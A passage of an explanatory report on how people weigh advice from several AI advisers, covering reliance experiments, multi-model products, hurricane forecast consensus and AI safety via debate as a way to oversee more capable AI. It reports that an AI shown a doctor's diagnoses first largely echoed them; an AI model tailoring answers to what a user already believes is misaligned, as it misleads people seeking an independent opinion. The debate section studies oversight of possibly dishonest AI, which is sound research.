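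- *Keeping a correct answer* (relative self-reliance, or RSR). Among the cases in which the participant was right and the advice was wrong, this is the share in which the participant did not change.

Suppose a participant disagrees with an adviser 20 times, and the adviser is right in 12 of these cases. If she switches to the adviser's answer in 9 of the 12 and keeps her own in 4 of the other 8, she scores 75% for switching and 50% for keeping her answer.

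Neither score means much alone. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% and 0%, someone who never follows it scores 0% and 100%, and someone who follows it at random 60% of the time scores about 60% and 40%. Each pair adds up to 100%, so only a total above 100% shows any ability to tell good advice from bad. The participant in the example has a total of 125%.

The first step makes the experiment less realistic, because people who use AI at work often see its advice straight away. Some researchers skip this step and report overreliance as a share of all wrong advice and underreliance as a share of all correct advice.

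### What one faulty adviser can do

A single bad adviser can mislead even professionals. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary AI model that explained its predictions than without AI, and 11.3 points less accurate with a systematically biased model. Explaining the biased predictions by showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore accuracy.

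Training does not remove the danger. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half the doctors, three of the AI's suggestions contained deliberate errors. One case described a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case.

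Doctors given flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given only accurate advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so, unlike the American study, it does not show that bad advice is worse than none.

### Adding a second opinion

A second adviser could protect people from a faulty one by contradicting it. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three experiments with online workers, who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model advised them on every review and was right on 15. The workers saw its answer before giving their own.

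In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another worker's answer. The researchers chose peers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. With the peers who agreed with the AI most often, participants followed wrong advice 12 percentage points less often but rejected correct advice 6 points more often.

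The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the second change mattered more. Together, the two changes imply a loss in accuracy of about 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. If people reacted the same way to a worse AI, the second opinion would improve their accuracy when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time.

The second opinions were also poor. The published agreement rates imply that the peers who agreed with the AI most were right on about 72% of the reviews, while those who agreed least were right on about 42%, worse than a coin toss. When one of the least accurate peers contradicted the AI, the chance that the AI was wrong rose only from 25% to 26%. A contradiction from one of the more accurate peers raised it to 43%, so it deserved more attention. Yet the least accurate peers reduced people's reliance on the AI the most. Participants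 had no record of how accurate either kind of peer had been.

The second experiment, with 516 people, labeled the same second opinions as coming from either another worker or another AI. The label made no significant difference. All of the second opinions came from people, so the experiment doesn't show how participants would respond to a second AI's actual mistakes. In two of the four versions, participants who saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than those who saw none.

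In the third experiment, with 336 people, participants could click a button to request a second opinion. Only 34% of those with access to the better peers and 39% of those with access to the worst ones ever did. The 31 people who consulted a better peer at least once followed 47% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 61% among similar people who had no button. They did not reject significantly more of its correct advice. People who consulted the worst peers also followed less of the AI's wrong advice, but they rejected more of its correct advice.

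Lu and colleagues see promise in letting people choose when to ask, but the AI was wrong about only five reviews, so the improvement amounts to less than one review per person. Matching people by age, education and similar traits also cannot rule out that those who asked were more careful to begin with. With the better peers, they were only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong, asking about 51% of the reviews it got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

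Another problem is that the median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, although the 20 reviews contained at least 5,600 words. Most people can only have skimmed the reviews, so the results mainly describe quick decisions based on the advisers' answers.

### Panels of three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba used the full three-step design and made participants read the advice. Each of their 260 participants, online workers in Asia, judged 50 cases with advice from one, three or five AIs. Depending on the group, they predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet someone again. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average.

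The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach an answer through a series of tests, such as whether a person is over 40. Each was right on exactly 70% of the cases. A language model turned the main reasons for each tree's answer into a short explanation, and participants had to identify those reasons before continuing.

People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the tasks. On the income task, mean accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one and 68% with three. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on either task. On the reoffending task, the number of AIs made no significant difference.

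The paper concludes that larger panels bring no further benefit, but the evidence for this is weak. Each group had only about 30 people, and the advantage of five AIs over one in the dating task narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064), so a modest benefit from the larger panel remains possible.

How the votes divided had a clearer effect. The table shows what people did when they had first disagreed with the majority of a five-AI panel:

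| Task | Vote | Switched when the majority was right | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5–0 | 99% | 20% |
| Income | 4–1 | 80% | 51% |
| Income | 3–2 | 31% | 68% |
| Reoffending | 5–0 | 68% | 58% |
| Reoffending | 4–1 | 35% | 50% |
| Reoffending | 3–2 | 22% | 84% |
| Dating | 5–0 | 63% | 44% |
| Dating | 4–1 | 43% | 62% |
| Dating | 3–2 | 24% | 67% |

On the income task, a unanimous panel led people to accept nearly all of its correct advice, but also to abandon 80% of their own correct answers. A single dissenter seems to have helped people keep some of those answers, though the difference between 5–0 and 4–1 votes in the last column is not significant for any task and is reversed for reoffending.

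The three-AI panels provide better evidence. When one of the three dissented, the share of correct answers that people kept rose from 21% to 60% on income, from 42% to 75% on reoffending and from 32% to 65% on dating. But the rate at which people switched to correct advice fell, in the same order, from 90% to 46%, from 54% to 31% and from 59% to 37%. With or without a dissenter, the two percentages added up to between 91% and 111%, close to the 100% expected of someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, so the dissenter made people more independent but hardly any better at judging which answer was right.

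After a 3–2 vote, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too many conflicting opinions. Another explanation is that the vote contained little information. If the AIs' errors were independent, a 3–2 or 2–1 vote would count as much as a single opinion, but people gave these votes less weight. When a single AI contradicted them on the income task, they switched to its answer 54% of the time. They switched 44% of the time when a 2–1 majority contradicted them, and 30% of the time when a 3–2 majority did. The other tasks show the same order. This caution may be sensible, since advisers are more likely to split on hard cases.

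People may change their answers to match a group's because they think the group is probably right (informational conformity) or because they want to fit in or avoid disapproval (normative conformity). Informational conformity seems to matter more with AI panels. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". A few others described feeling pushed, but average ratings of pressure from the AIs were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers also gave 88 new participants three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. These features could have increased the social pressure, but they did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

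### Agreement between parts of one system

Following a unanimous panel was partly reasonable in that experiment, because the AIs were usually right when they all agreed. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed this justification in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable.

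The language model GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. The third assessment was the system's advice. Half of the participants saw only this advice, and half also saw the other two assessments. The researchers selected the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not those two assessments agreed, so their agreement was no evidence that the advice was right.

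| | Only the advice shown | Separate assessments also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: people followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agree: people rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagree: people followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagree: people rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing that the assessments disagreed had almost no effect. Showing agreement still raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the cars where the assessments agreed, because the AI was usually right. If people followed right and wrong advice at the rates observed here, showing agreement would lower accuracy when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

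No group was as accurate as the advice itself, which was right 75% of the time. Average accuracy ranged from 61.8% for people who saw only the advice to 66.9% for those who also saw the separate assessments and written explanations. When participants rejected the advice, they were wrong about two-thirds of the time. In this experiment, people would have made more correct decisions by always following the AI than by examining each case, although they would have accepted all of its errors.

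The car buyers' lack of response to disagreement is surprising, because second opinions that contradicted the AI reduced reliance on it in the film-review experiments. The car buyers also saw a combined assessment, which may have seemed to settle the conflict, while participants in the film-review experiments had to settle it themselves. This might explain the different results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

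Mishra and colleagues also point out that the assessments came from one model, which could repeat the same mistake each time. Their experiment therefore shows how people respond to visible agreement, but they might respond differently to opinions from several companies' models. Only eight cars in each half of the table had wrong advice, so the figures for rejecting errors are less certain than those for following correct advice.

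### Choosing an adviser by its reasons

When a question has no correct answer, an overseer may choose the adviser that shares their views. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated two ways an adviser can do this. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation.

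Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. For someone who valued care for others above achievement, the first recommended going to the party because it would show care for the friend. The second also recommended going, because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. When participants picked the adviser they would want to ask, 40% of their choices went to the third, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. The first received 31% and the second 29%.

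Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative if it rests on values they hold. But only the third adviser recommended the less expected option, so it would attract everyone who preferred that option, while the other two split the rest. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking. Someone who puts friends first may still want to stay home before a presentation, so some people who picked the third adviser may already have preferred its decision.

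The third adviser also lost its lead when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job applicants. Many refused to use any of them, and refusals rose from 12% for consulting an adviser to 27% for letting it draft a message and 38% for letting it act. People may therefore like an adviser's reasoning without trusting it to make the decision.

Choosing by shared values can make sense for the birthday party, but it is a poor way to decide which of two advisers is right about a drug dose, because either answer can come with appealing reasons.

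### How current products show disagreement

Several companies now sell tools that send one question to multiple models. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council in February 2026. It sends the question to three models, and a fourth, which Thomson Reuters calls a chair, writes a single answer. According to AI News' *Perplexity Launches Model Council to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, the chair resolves discrepancies where it can and shows where the other models agree and differ. Gend's *Perplexity Model Council* also describes a table that lists agreements, disagreements and points that only one model made.

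The next month, Microsoft announced its own Council as part of Researcher, a tool that writes long reports (Constellation Research, *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model*, 2026). GPT and Claude each write a report, and Council displays both in full. A third model then adds what Microsoft calls a cover letter, which describes where the reports agree, where they differ and what each contributes alone. In its instructions, Microsoft invites the user to choose one report or combine them "with higher confidence".

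Microsoft's design preserves more of the disagreement, because a warning that appears in only one report remains there in full even if the cover letter omits it. In Perplexity's design, the fourth model might resolve a disagreement wrongly before the user thinks about it. People may also make no use of a conflict they can see, as happened in the used-car experiment when the system also gave them a combined answer. It would be worth testing whether people examine a disagreement more closely if the product shows its combined answer only afterwards.

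Highlighting agreement seems riskier. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* tells users that a finding both models reach independently is a stronger signal, but that depends on how independent the models' errors are. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, unanimous AIs also made people more confident, and in the used-car experiment, visible agreement made people reject fewer errors. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, though they note that this would help only if conflict predicts errors. Users would also need to know that an answer shown without a warning can still be wrong.

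Given the experiments, the number of models in these products is reasonable. No evidence yet shows that five models would help people more than Perplexity's three. When Microsoft's two models disagree, neither answer has a majority, so the user at least can't decide by counting.

Users must select Council from a menu, according to ForkLog, while Researcher's standard mode has one model review another's draft. Council is therefore like the button that about two-thirds of participants never pressed in the third film-review experiment. A user who selects Council only when an answer looks doubtful will also miss errors that look convincing.

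Neither product's published steps ask users to record their own answer first. Doing so would let users see when the models had swayed them, but evidence that it improves decisions is weak. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 doctors listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. The doctors' overall accuracy did not improve when they recorded their own judgement first. In another trial, 70 doctors scored 85% on average when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the doctors gave theirs first, a difference that was not statistically significant.

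The second trial did show that telling an AI one's own answer can influence the AI's answer. In an analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them first, and 3% if it had answered before seeing them. Users who want an independent opinion should therefore write down their own answer but not include it in what they ask the AI.

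### What the experiments leave out

The participants in the experiments with several advisers were lay people, and most faced no serious consequences for being wrong. They may be more like someone asking chatbots about an unfamiliar subject than a doctor comparing two diagnostic tools. Expertise offers some protection from bad advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

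The tasks were also simpler than most real conflicts. Participants had two possible answers and could not look up a missing fact, question an adviser or say that both were wrong. Those are often the best responses to a disagreement, so the experiments may underestimate how well a capable overseer could handle one. A Council user who sees different sales figures in two reports can check the company's accounts, but a participant who saw two predictions about a defendant could only pick one.

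None of the three main studies showed people the opinions of several different language models. The second opinions on the film reviews came from other workers, the panels consisted of decision trees, and the car assessments came from one model. The researchers used advisers that were wrong 25% to 30% of the time, partly to produce enough errors to study. Users of a more accurate panel would see fewer errors but, like the doctors who receive drug alerts, might stop examining each case.

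Finally, the participants had little chance to learn. The car buyers never found out whether their decisions were correct, and Tsuchiya and Baba's participants saw the correct answers for only three practice cases. An overseer who uses the same advisers for months and sees the results might learn when a disagreement matters.

A hospital or company could test this with its own staff. Bihorac suggests that a hospital considering a diagnostic tool ask for a demonstration in which a doctor and the AI assess the same case separately, to see what happens when they disagree. A hospital testing two AI tools could also include cases that both get wrong, to find out whether its doctors notice.

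## Hurricane forecasters choosing between models

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center in Miami learn within days which of their advisers was right, an advantage that participants in those experiments rarely had. They also choose a position on a map instead of one of two answers, so they can pick a position between the ones their advisers predict.

### A new forecast every six hours

While a tropical storm or hurricane is active in the Atlantic or the eastern Pacific, a specialist at the Center issues an official forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the storm's expected position and wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the schedule. For example, a forecast begun at noon Universal Time comes out at three o'clock, whether or not the models agree.

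The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists several dozen models and combinations of models. Physics-based models, such as the American GFS and the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Statistical models predict a storm's behaviour from how earlier storms behaved. AI models learn patterns from decades of weather data. Google DeepMind's model, the most successful of these so far, makes 50 slightly different forecasts, and the Center uses their average.

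Some of the disagreement comes from timing. The noon run of the GFS finishes about an hour after the three o'clock deadline, so the forecaster uses the morning run and shifts it to match the storm's actual position at noon. The European model runs only every 12 hours, so its forecast may be based on older observations than the other models' forecasts.

The predicted tracks usually start close together and spread out over the following days. The forecaster has to draw one official track through them, and also writes a signed public discussion, which typically explains how uncertain the forecast is and where the models differ.

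### Averaging the models

The simplest way to combine the tracks is to average the predicted positions for each time. In 2026, the Center's plain average for storm tracks gives equal weight to six members, including DeepMind's model. If one model puts the storm too far east and another too far west, their errors partly cancel.

A corrected consensus uses the models' past errors as well. The Center's version is called HCCA, short for HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach, after the research programme that produced it. In outline, it works like this:

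1. Compare each model's past forecasts with where the storms went.
2. Estimate each model's bias, meaning its habitual error in one direction, and correct the new forecast for it.
3. Give more weight to the models that performed better.
4. Add up the weighted positions.

HCCA's actual weights come from fitting the models' forecasts to past storms, but a simpler rule shows the principle. It weights each model by the inverse square of its typical error (strictly, the root-mean-square error). Suppose model A's typical error is 60 nautical miles and model B's is 90. A nautical mile is about 1.85 kilometres. Then A's weight is

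(1/60²) / (1/60² + 1/90²) = 8,100 / 11,700 ≈ 0.69,

and B's is about 0.31. If the two predicted positions are 130 nautical miles apart, the combined forecast is 40 from A's position and 90 from B's.

The weighted average has a typical error of 1/√(1/60² + 1/90²), or about 50 nautical miles. A plain average of the two would have a typical error of about 54, so averaging accounts for about 6 of the 10 miles of improvement over A's 60, and the weights account for the other 4.

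These figures assume that both models are unbiased and that their errors are independent. If B always puts storms 50 nautical miles too far east, the combined forecast will be about 15 too far east on average, which is why HCCA corrects for bias. But biases can change from year to year. In 2025 the official five-day Atlantic forecasts were on average 120 nautical miles east-northeast of the storms' actual positions. Over the previous five years that bias had been 11 nautical miles, so a correction based on those years would have removed little of the 2025 bias.

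Correlated errors reduce the value of combining forecasts, as they do with a panel of language models. If the correlation between A's and B's errors is 0.5, the 69:31 combination has a typical error slightly above 60, so using A alone would be slightly better. The best weights would be 86:14, but they would lower the error only to 59. Once the correlation reaches two-thirds (60/90), B should get no weight.

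Weather models share sources of error. At least three of the specialised hurricane models on the Center's list take their starting conditions from the GFS, and AI models learn from data that physics-based models helped produce.

Weighting by track record helps, but not reliably. HCCA beat the plain average at every lead time in the Atlantic in 2025, but across 2023 to 2025 the plain average was slightly better at the longer lead times. *An evaluation of the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)* (2017), by HCCA's developers Simon and Penny, likewise found that its performance relative to an equal-weight average could vary from one forecast to the next.

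### How the official forecasts compare

Every year the Center publishes the errors of its own forecasts alongside those of the models. The table gives average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues' report. All the errors in a column come from the same set of forecasts.

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
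|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| HCCA | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| Plain average | 36.2 | 98.8 | 189.7 | 64.7 | 128.3 |
| European model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| GFS | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |

The forecasters beat the plain average throughout, and beat HCCA everywhere except at five days in the Atlantic. DeepMind's model beat the forecasters in most cases. Its error was 18% smaller than the official one at three days in the Atlantic and 22% smaller at five days in the eastern Pacific, though Cangialosi and colleagues describe its short-range advantage in the Atlantic as slight.

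Before DeepMind's model arrived, a single model seldom beat the forecasters for long. Over 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts had about the same skill as the consensus methods, and the best individual model in that comparison, the European one, was about 5% less skilful. In 2024 the official forecasts outperformed the individual models in almost all cases, according to PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?*

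DeepMind's lead has lasted into a second season. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at the Miami television station WPLG Local 10, reported the results up to 6 September in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones, while HCCA's were the best.

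Google DeepMind (2026) said in an August summary of its *Nature* paper that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The Center's figures for 2025 roughly support this. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's average error was 66.5 nautical miles at three days, and the European model's was 65.2 at two days.

Forecasters aim for consistency as well as accuracy. Officials may order an evacuation based on a forecast, and a track that swings back and forth every six hours makes that decision harder. Lowry writes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. When a model's track shifts, forecasters tend to move the official track only part of the way until later runs confirm the change.

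Hurricane Lowell, which brushed past the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, illustrates the trade-off. DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around before they settled on an eastward shift. The official track moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecasts had found the right track sooner.

### Hurricane Joaquin

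On the morning of 30 September 2015, Hurricane Joaquin was drifting southwest towards the Bahamas. Most models predicted that it would turn north and move inland over the mid-Atlantic states. The European model predicted that it would stay at sea, between North America and Bermuda.

In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Joaquin Discussion Number 11* (2015), the forecaster on duty described a disagreement between the European model and most others. The European model took the storm further south over the next day or two, where a weather system to its northeast would pull it east. The forecaster leaned towards the majority but placed the official track east of the consensus, "out of deference to the ECMWF", the European Centre. He warned that anything from a direct hit by a major hurricane to a track far from the coast was possible. The Center had also arranged a research flight for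 that afternoon and extra weather balloons, hoping new data would bring the models closer together.

At five o'clock that afternoon the Center moved the track closer to the coast. It said its confidence remained low because "one normally excellent model" still kept Joaquin far from the coast, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Joaquin*. The other models' tracks began to shift offshore that night, and by Friday nearly all of them agreed with the European model. Joaquin struck the central Bahamas as a major hurricane, then headed out to sea. The Florida news outlet WOKV reports that the errors in official track forecasts made three to five days ahead were more than double the average for the previous five years.

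Brennan, Penny and Majumdar (2016), in *An Analysis of Model Track Forecast Errors in Hurricane Joaquin (2015)*, traced the failure partly to how the models represented the storm. The GFS simulated a weaker, shallower Joaquin than the European model did, which seems to have kept the GFS track too far north, where different winds would steer the storm. Their investigation was preliminary, but it suggests that the models' long-range disagreement began with an error over the first two days.

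Weighting by track record would probably not have prevented this. The meteorologist Bob Henson notes in *Why Did the ECMWF Forecast Joaquin So Well?* (2015) that the GFS and the European model had been virtually tied in forecasting hurricane tracks over 2011 to 2014. They would have received nearly equal weights, and the other models would still have pulled the average towards the coast.

The storm's behaviour was a better clue. Forecasters noted in the morning discussion that Joaquin had already moved slightly south of the previous forecast track, and the European model was the one that predicted more southward movement. This evidence was weak at the time and is easier to appreciate with hindsight. Still, a forecaster can check the models' short-range predictions against the storm every six hours, and those checks may show which model's long-range forecast deserves more weight.

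Averaging also works poorly when the models fall into two groups. Suppose five models put a storm at the same point on the coast and a sixth puts it 600 miles out to sea. The plain average is 100 miles offshore, where no model puts the storm. That forecast will be off by 100 miles if the five models are right and by 500 miles if the sixth is right. Averaging limits the worst error, but a coastal mayor needs to know that the storm could either hit the coast or stay far out at sea.

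The Center's map surrounds the official track with a cone whose width depends on the Center's errors in recent years, not on how much the models disagree about the current storm. Henson points out that nobody could have seen from the cone how sharply the leading models differed over Joaquin. The Center's written discussion did describe the disagreement, but people who looked only at the map would not have seen it.

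Siding with the model that disagrees with the others does not always work. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, the GFS kept predicting a turn out to sea that never happened, and its average five-day error exceeded 500 miles, according to Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025*. The National Hurricane Center reports in its slides on the storm that its own forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles.

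### When the record is a poor guide

Track records, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence, are unusually good in this field. Each storm's position eventually becomes known, and the Center issued 538 official forecasts for the two ocean basins in 2025. It also allows for easy and hard seasons by comparing every forecast with a simple model that uses only the storm's recent motion and the habits of past storms. The official forecast's skill is the percentage by which it reduces that model's error. For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, this was

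100 × (293.6 − 85.2) / 293.6 ≈ 71%.

Even so, hundreds of forecasts may cover only a few storms, and a model that misjudges a storm once will often misjudge it again six hours later. Cangialosi and Franklin (2016), in *Forecast Verification Report 2015 Hurricane Season*, found that the European model was the only one to beat the official Atlantic forecasts consistently in 2015. But more than a third of the four- and five-day forecasts were of a single storm, Hurricane Joaquin. DeepMind's five-day results for the Atlantic in 2025 rest on 59 forecasts of at most 11 named storms. NOAA, the Center's parent agency, notes in a presentation that the best model often changes from one season to the next.

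A good record on one question may also be weak evidence of skill on another. The European Centre's AI model predicted tracks very well in 2025, but Lowry reports that its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 storms. The model is probably better now than its old record suggests, but the tests may overstate its ability because the developers already knew where it had gone wrong.

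The Center has to start by testing a new model on past storms. DeepMind trained its model on storms from 1979 to 2018, so only later storms provide a fair test. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes 2025 as a season of experimentation that began with thorough checks of the new tools. Forecasters began using AI models in late June 2025, and the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus methods in 2026.

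A plain average can include a new model immediately because it weights every model equally, but a corrected consensus needs the model's past forecasts to calculate its weight. This may be why an earlier version of the Center's model list included DeepMind's model in the plain average but not in HCCA, which now includes it too.

Even a long track record can be a poor guide to how a model will handle an unusual storm, because the record comes mostly from ordinary ones. *Towards a Better Understanding of the Steering Flows*, a study of Hurricane Joaquin, calls the storm's southwestward movement climatologically rare and notes that normally reliable models failed to predict how long that movement would last. AI models might be especially vulnerable to such storms because they learn from past weather. It is somewhat reassuring that DeepMind's model performed best on Melissa, an exceptionally powerful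 hurricane, but one storm is too little evidence to be sure.

### Whether forecasters now follow the best AI model

DeepMind's model has beaten the official track forecasts at most lead times for two seasons, so forecasters have good reason to follow it. The results suggest that they are not simply copying it. If they were, the official errors would be close to the model's, but the gap at five days reached 30% in 2026. Lowell's steady official track is further evidence of the forecasters' independence.

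The forecasters may be giving the model too little weight. Applying the inverse-square rule to the three-day Atlantic errors for 2025 gives DeepMind's model 63% of the weight and HCCA 37%, assuming their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors were above about 0.76, the forecaster would get the most accurate track by using DeepMind's model alone. Part of the gap may come from keeping forecasts consistent, but the yearly averages are not enough to tell how much.

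A forecaster can also rely on DeepMind's model more than intended. Someone who gives equal weight to the plain average and to DeepMind's own track gives DeepMind's model 58% of the total weight, because it is also one of the six models in the average. As the Center adds the model to more of its consensus methods, their agreement with it will become weaker evidence that its track is right.

Forecasters still have information that the models may lack. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, says in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next and that an algorithm doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. Brown has an interest in defending his specialists' role, but the Center's figures give his view some support.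 The official forecasts detected rapid strengthening in Atlantic and eastern Pacific storms from 2023 to 2025 more often than the models they were compared with.

The Center seems aware of the temptation. In *What the Models Do and What they Don’t Do*, Cangialosi shows DeepMind's forecast for Melissa on a slide ironically titled "AI Has All the Answers" and asks whether this is enough information to base decisions on.

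The Center could use records it already keeps to test whether forecasters default to DeepMind's model. It could select the forecasts in which that model's track was far from the other models' tracks, and measure how far forecasters moved the official track towards DeepMind's. If they moved it just as far when DeepMind's track proved wrong as when it proved right, their judgement would be adding little to the choice between models, even if their average errors were falling.

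## Debates between AI systems before a human judge

A hurricane forecaster can compare two models' tracks, but neither model can explain what is wrong with the other's. Language models can argue, and an overseer who cannot judge their answers directly may still be able to judge the argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them:

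1. Two equally capable AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
4. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

Debate is mainly meant for training AI systems. An AI that keeps losing because opponents refute its answers should learn to give answers they can't refute, and it can then answer users without a debate. An overseer could also hold a debate to settle a single disagreement between advisers. Most experiments have tested this second use by measuring how often the judge picks the right answer.

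### Why honesty might win

The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because the opponent needs to expose only one of the liar's false statements. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear everything about both places, because each side picks the strongest objection to the other's recommendation.

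Irving and colleagues use an example about prime numbers to show how debate could let a judge settle a question they cannot check directly. Suppose Alice, one of two AI debaters, states how many primes there are below a trillion. She must also split that total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, chooses that half. They repeat this process, and after about 40 rounds they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

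A judge who can check only simple steps could in theory use a debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives conditions under which the side arguing for the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff.

Real judges may not meet such conditions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these proofs treat human judgements as correct by definition, whereas a real person may get a check wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that researchers should focus on learning rather than accept the "tempting" conclusion that people could supervise AI on any PSPACE problem. A winning argument may exist that no AI can learn to find.

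The first test of debate, by Irving and colleagues, used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When one AI revealed pixels to support the true digit and another revealed pixels to support a false one, the classifier chose the true digit 88.9% of the time, even though the second AI could pick whichever false digit worked best.

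### What human judges gain

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. That answer is right about half the time, and the judge doesn't know whether it is right in a given case.

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could show the judge short passages from the story, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions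 with language models as the debaters.

Judges in those experiments had little reason to favour either answer beforehand, but later studies recruited people who already held relevant beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

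The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

| Study | Debaters | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
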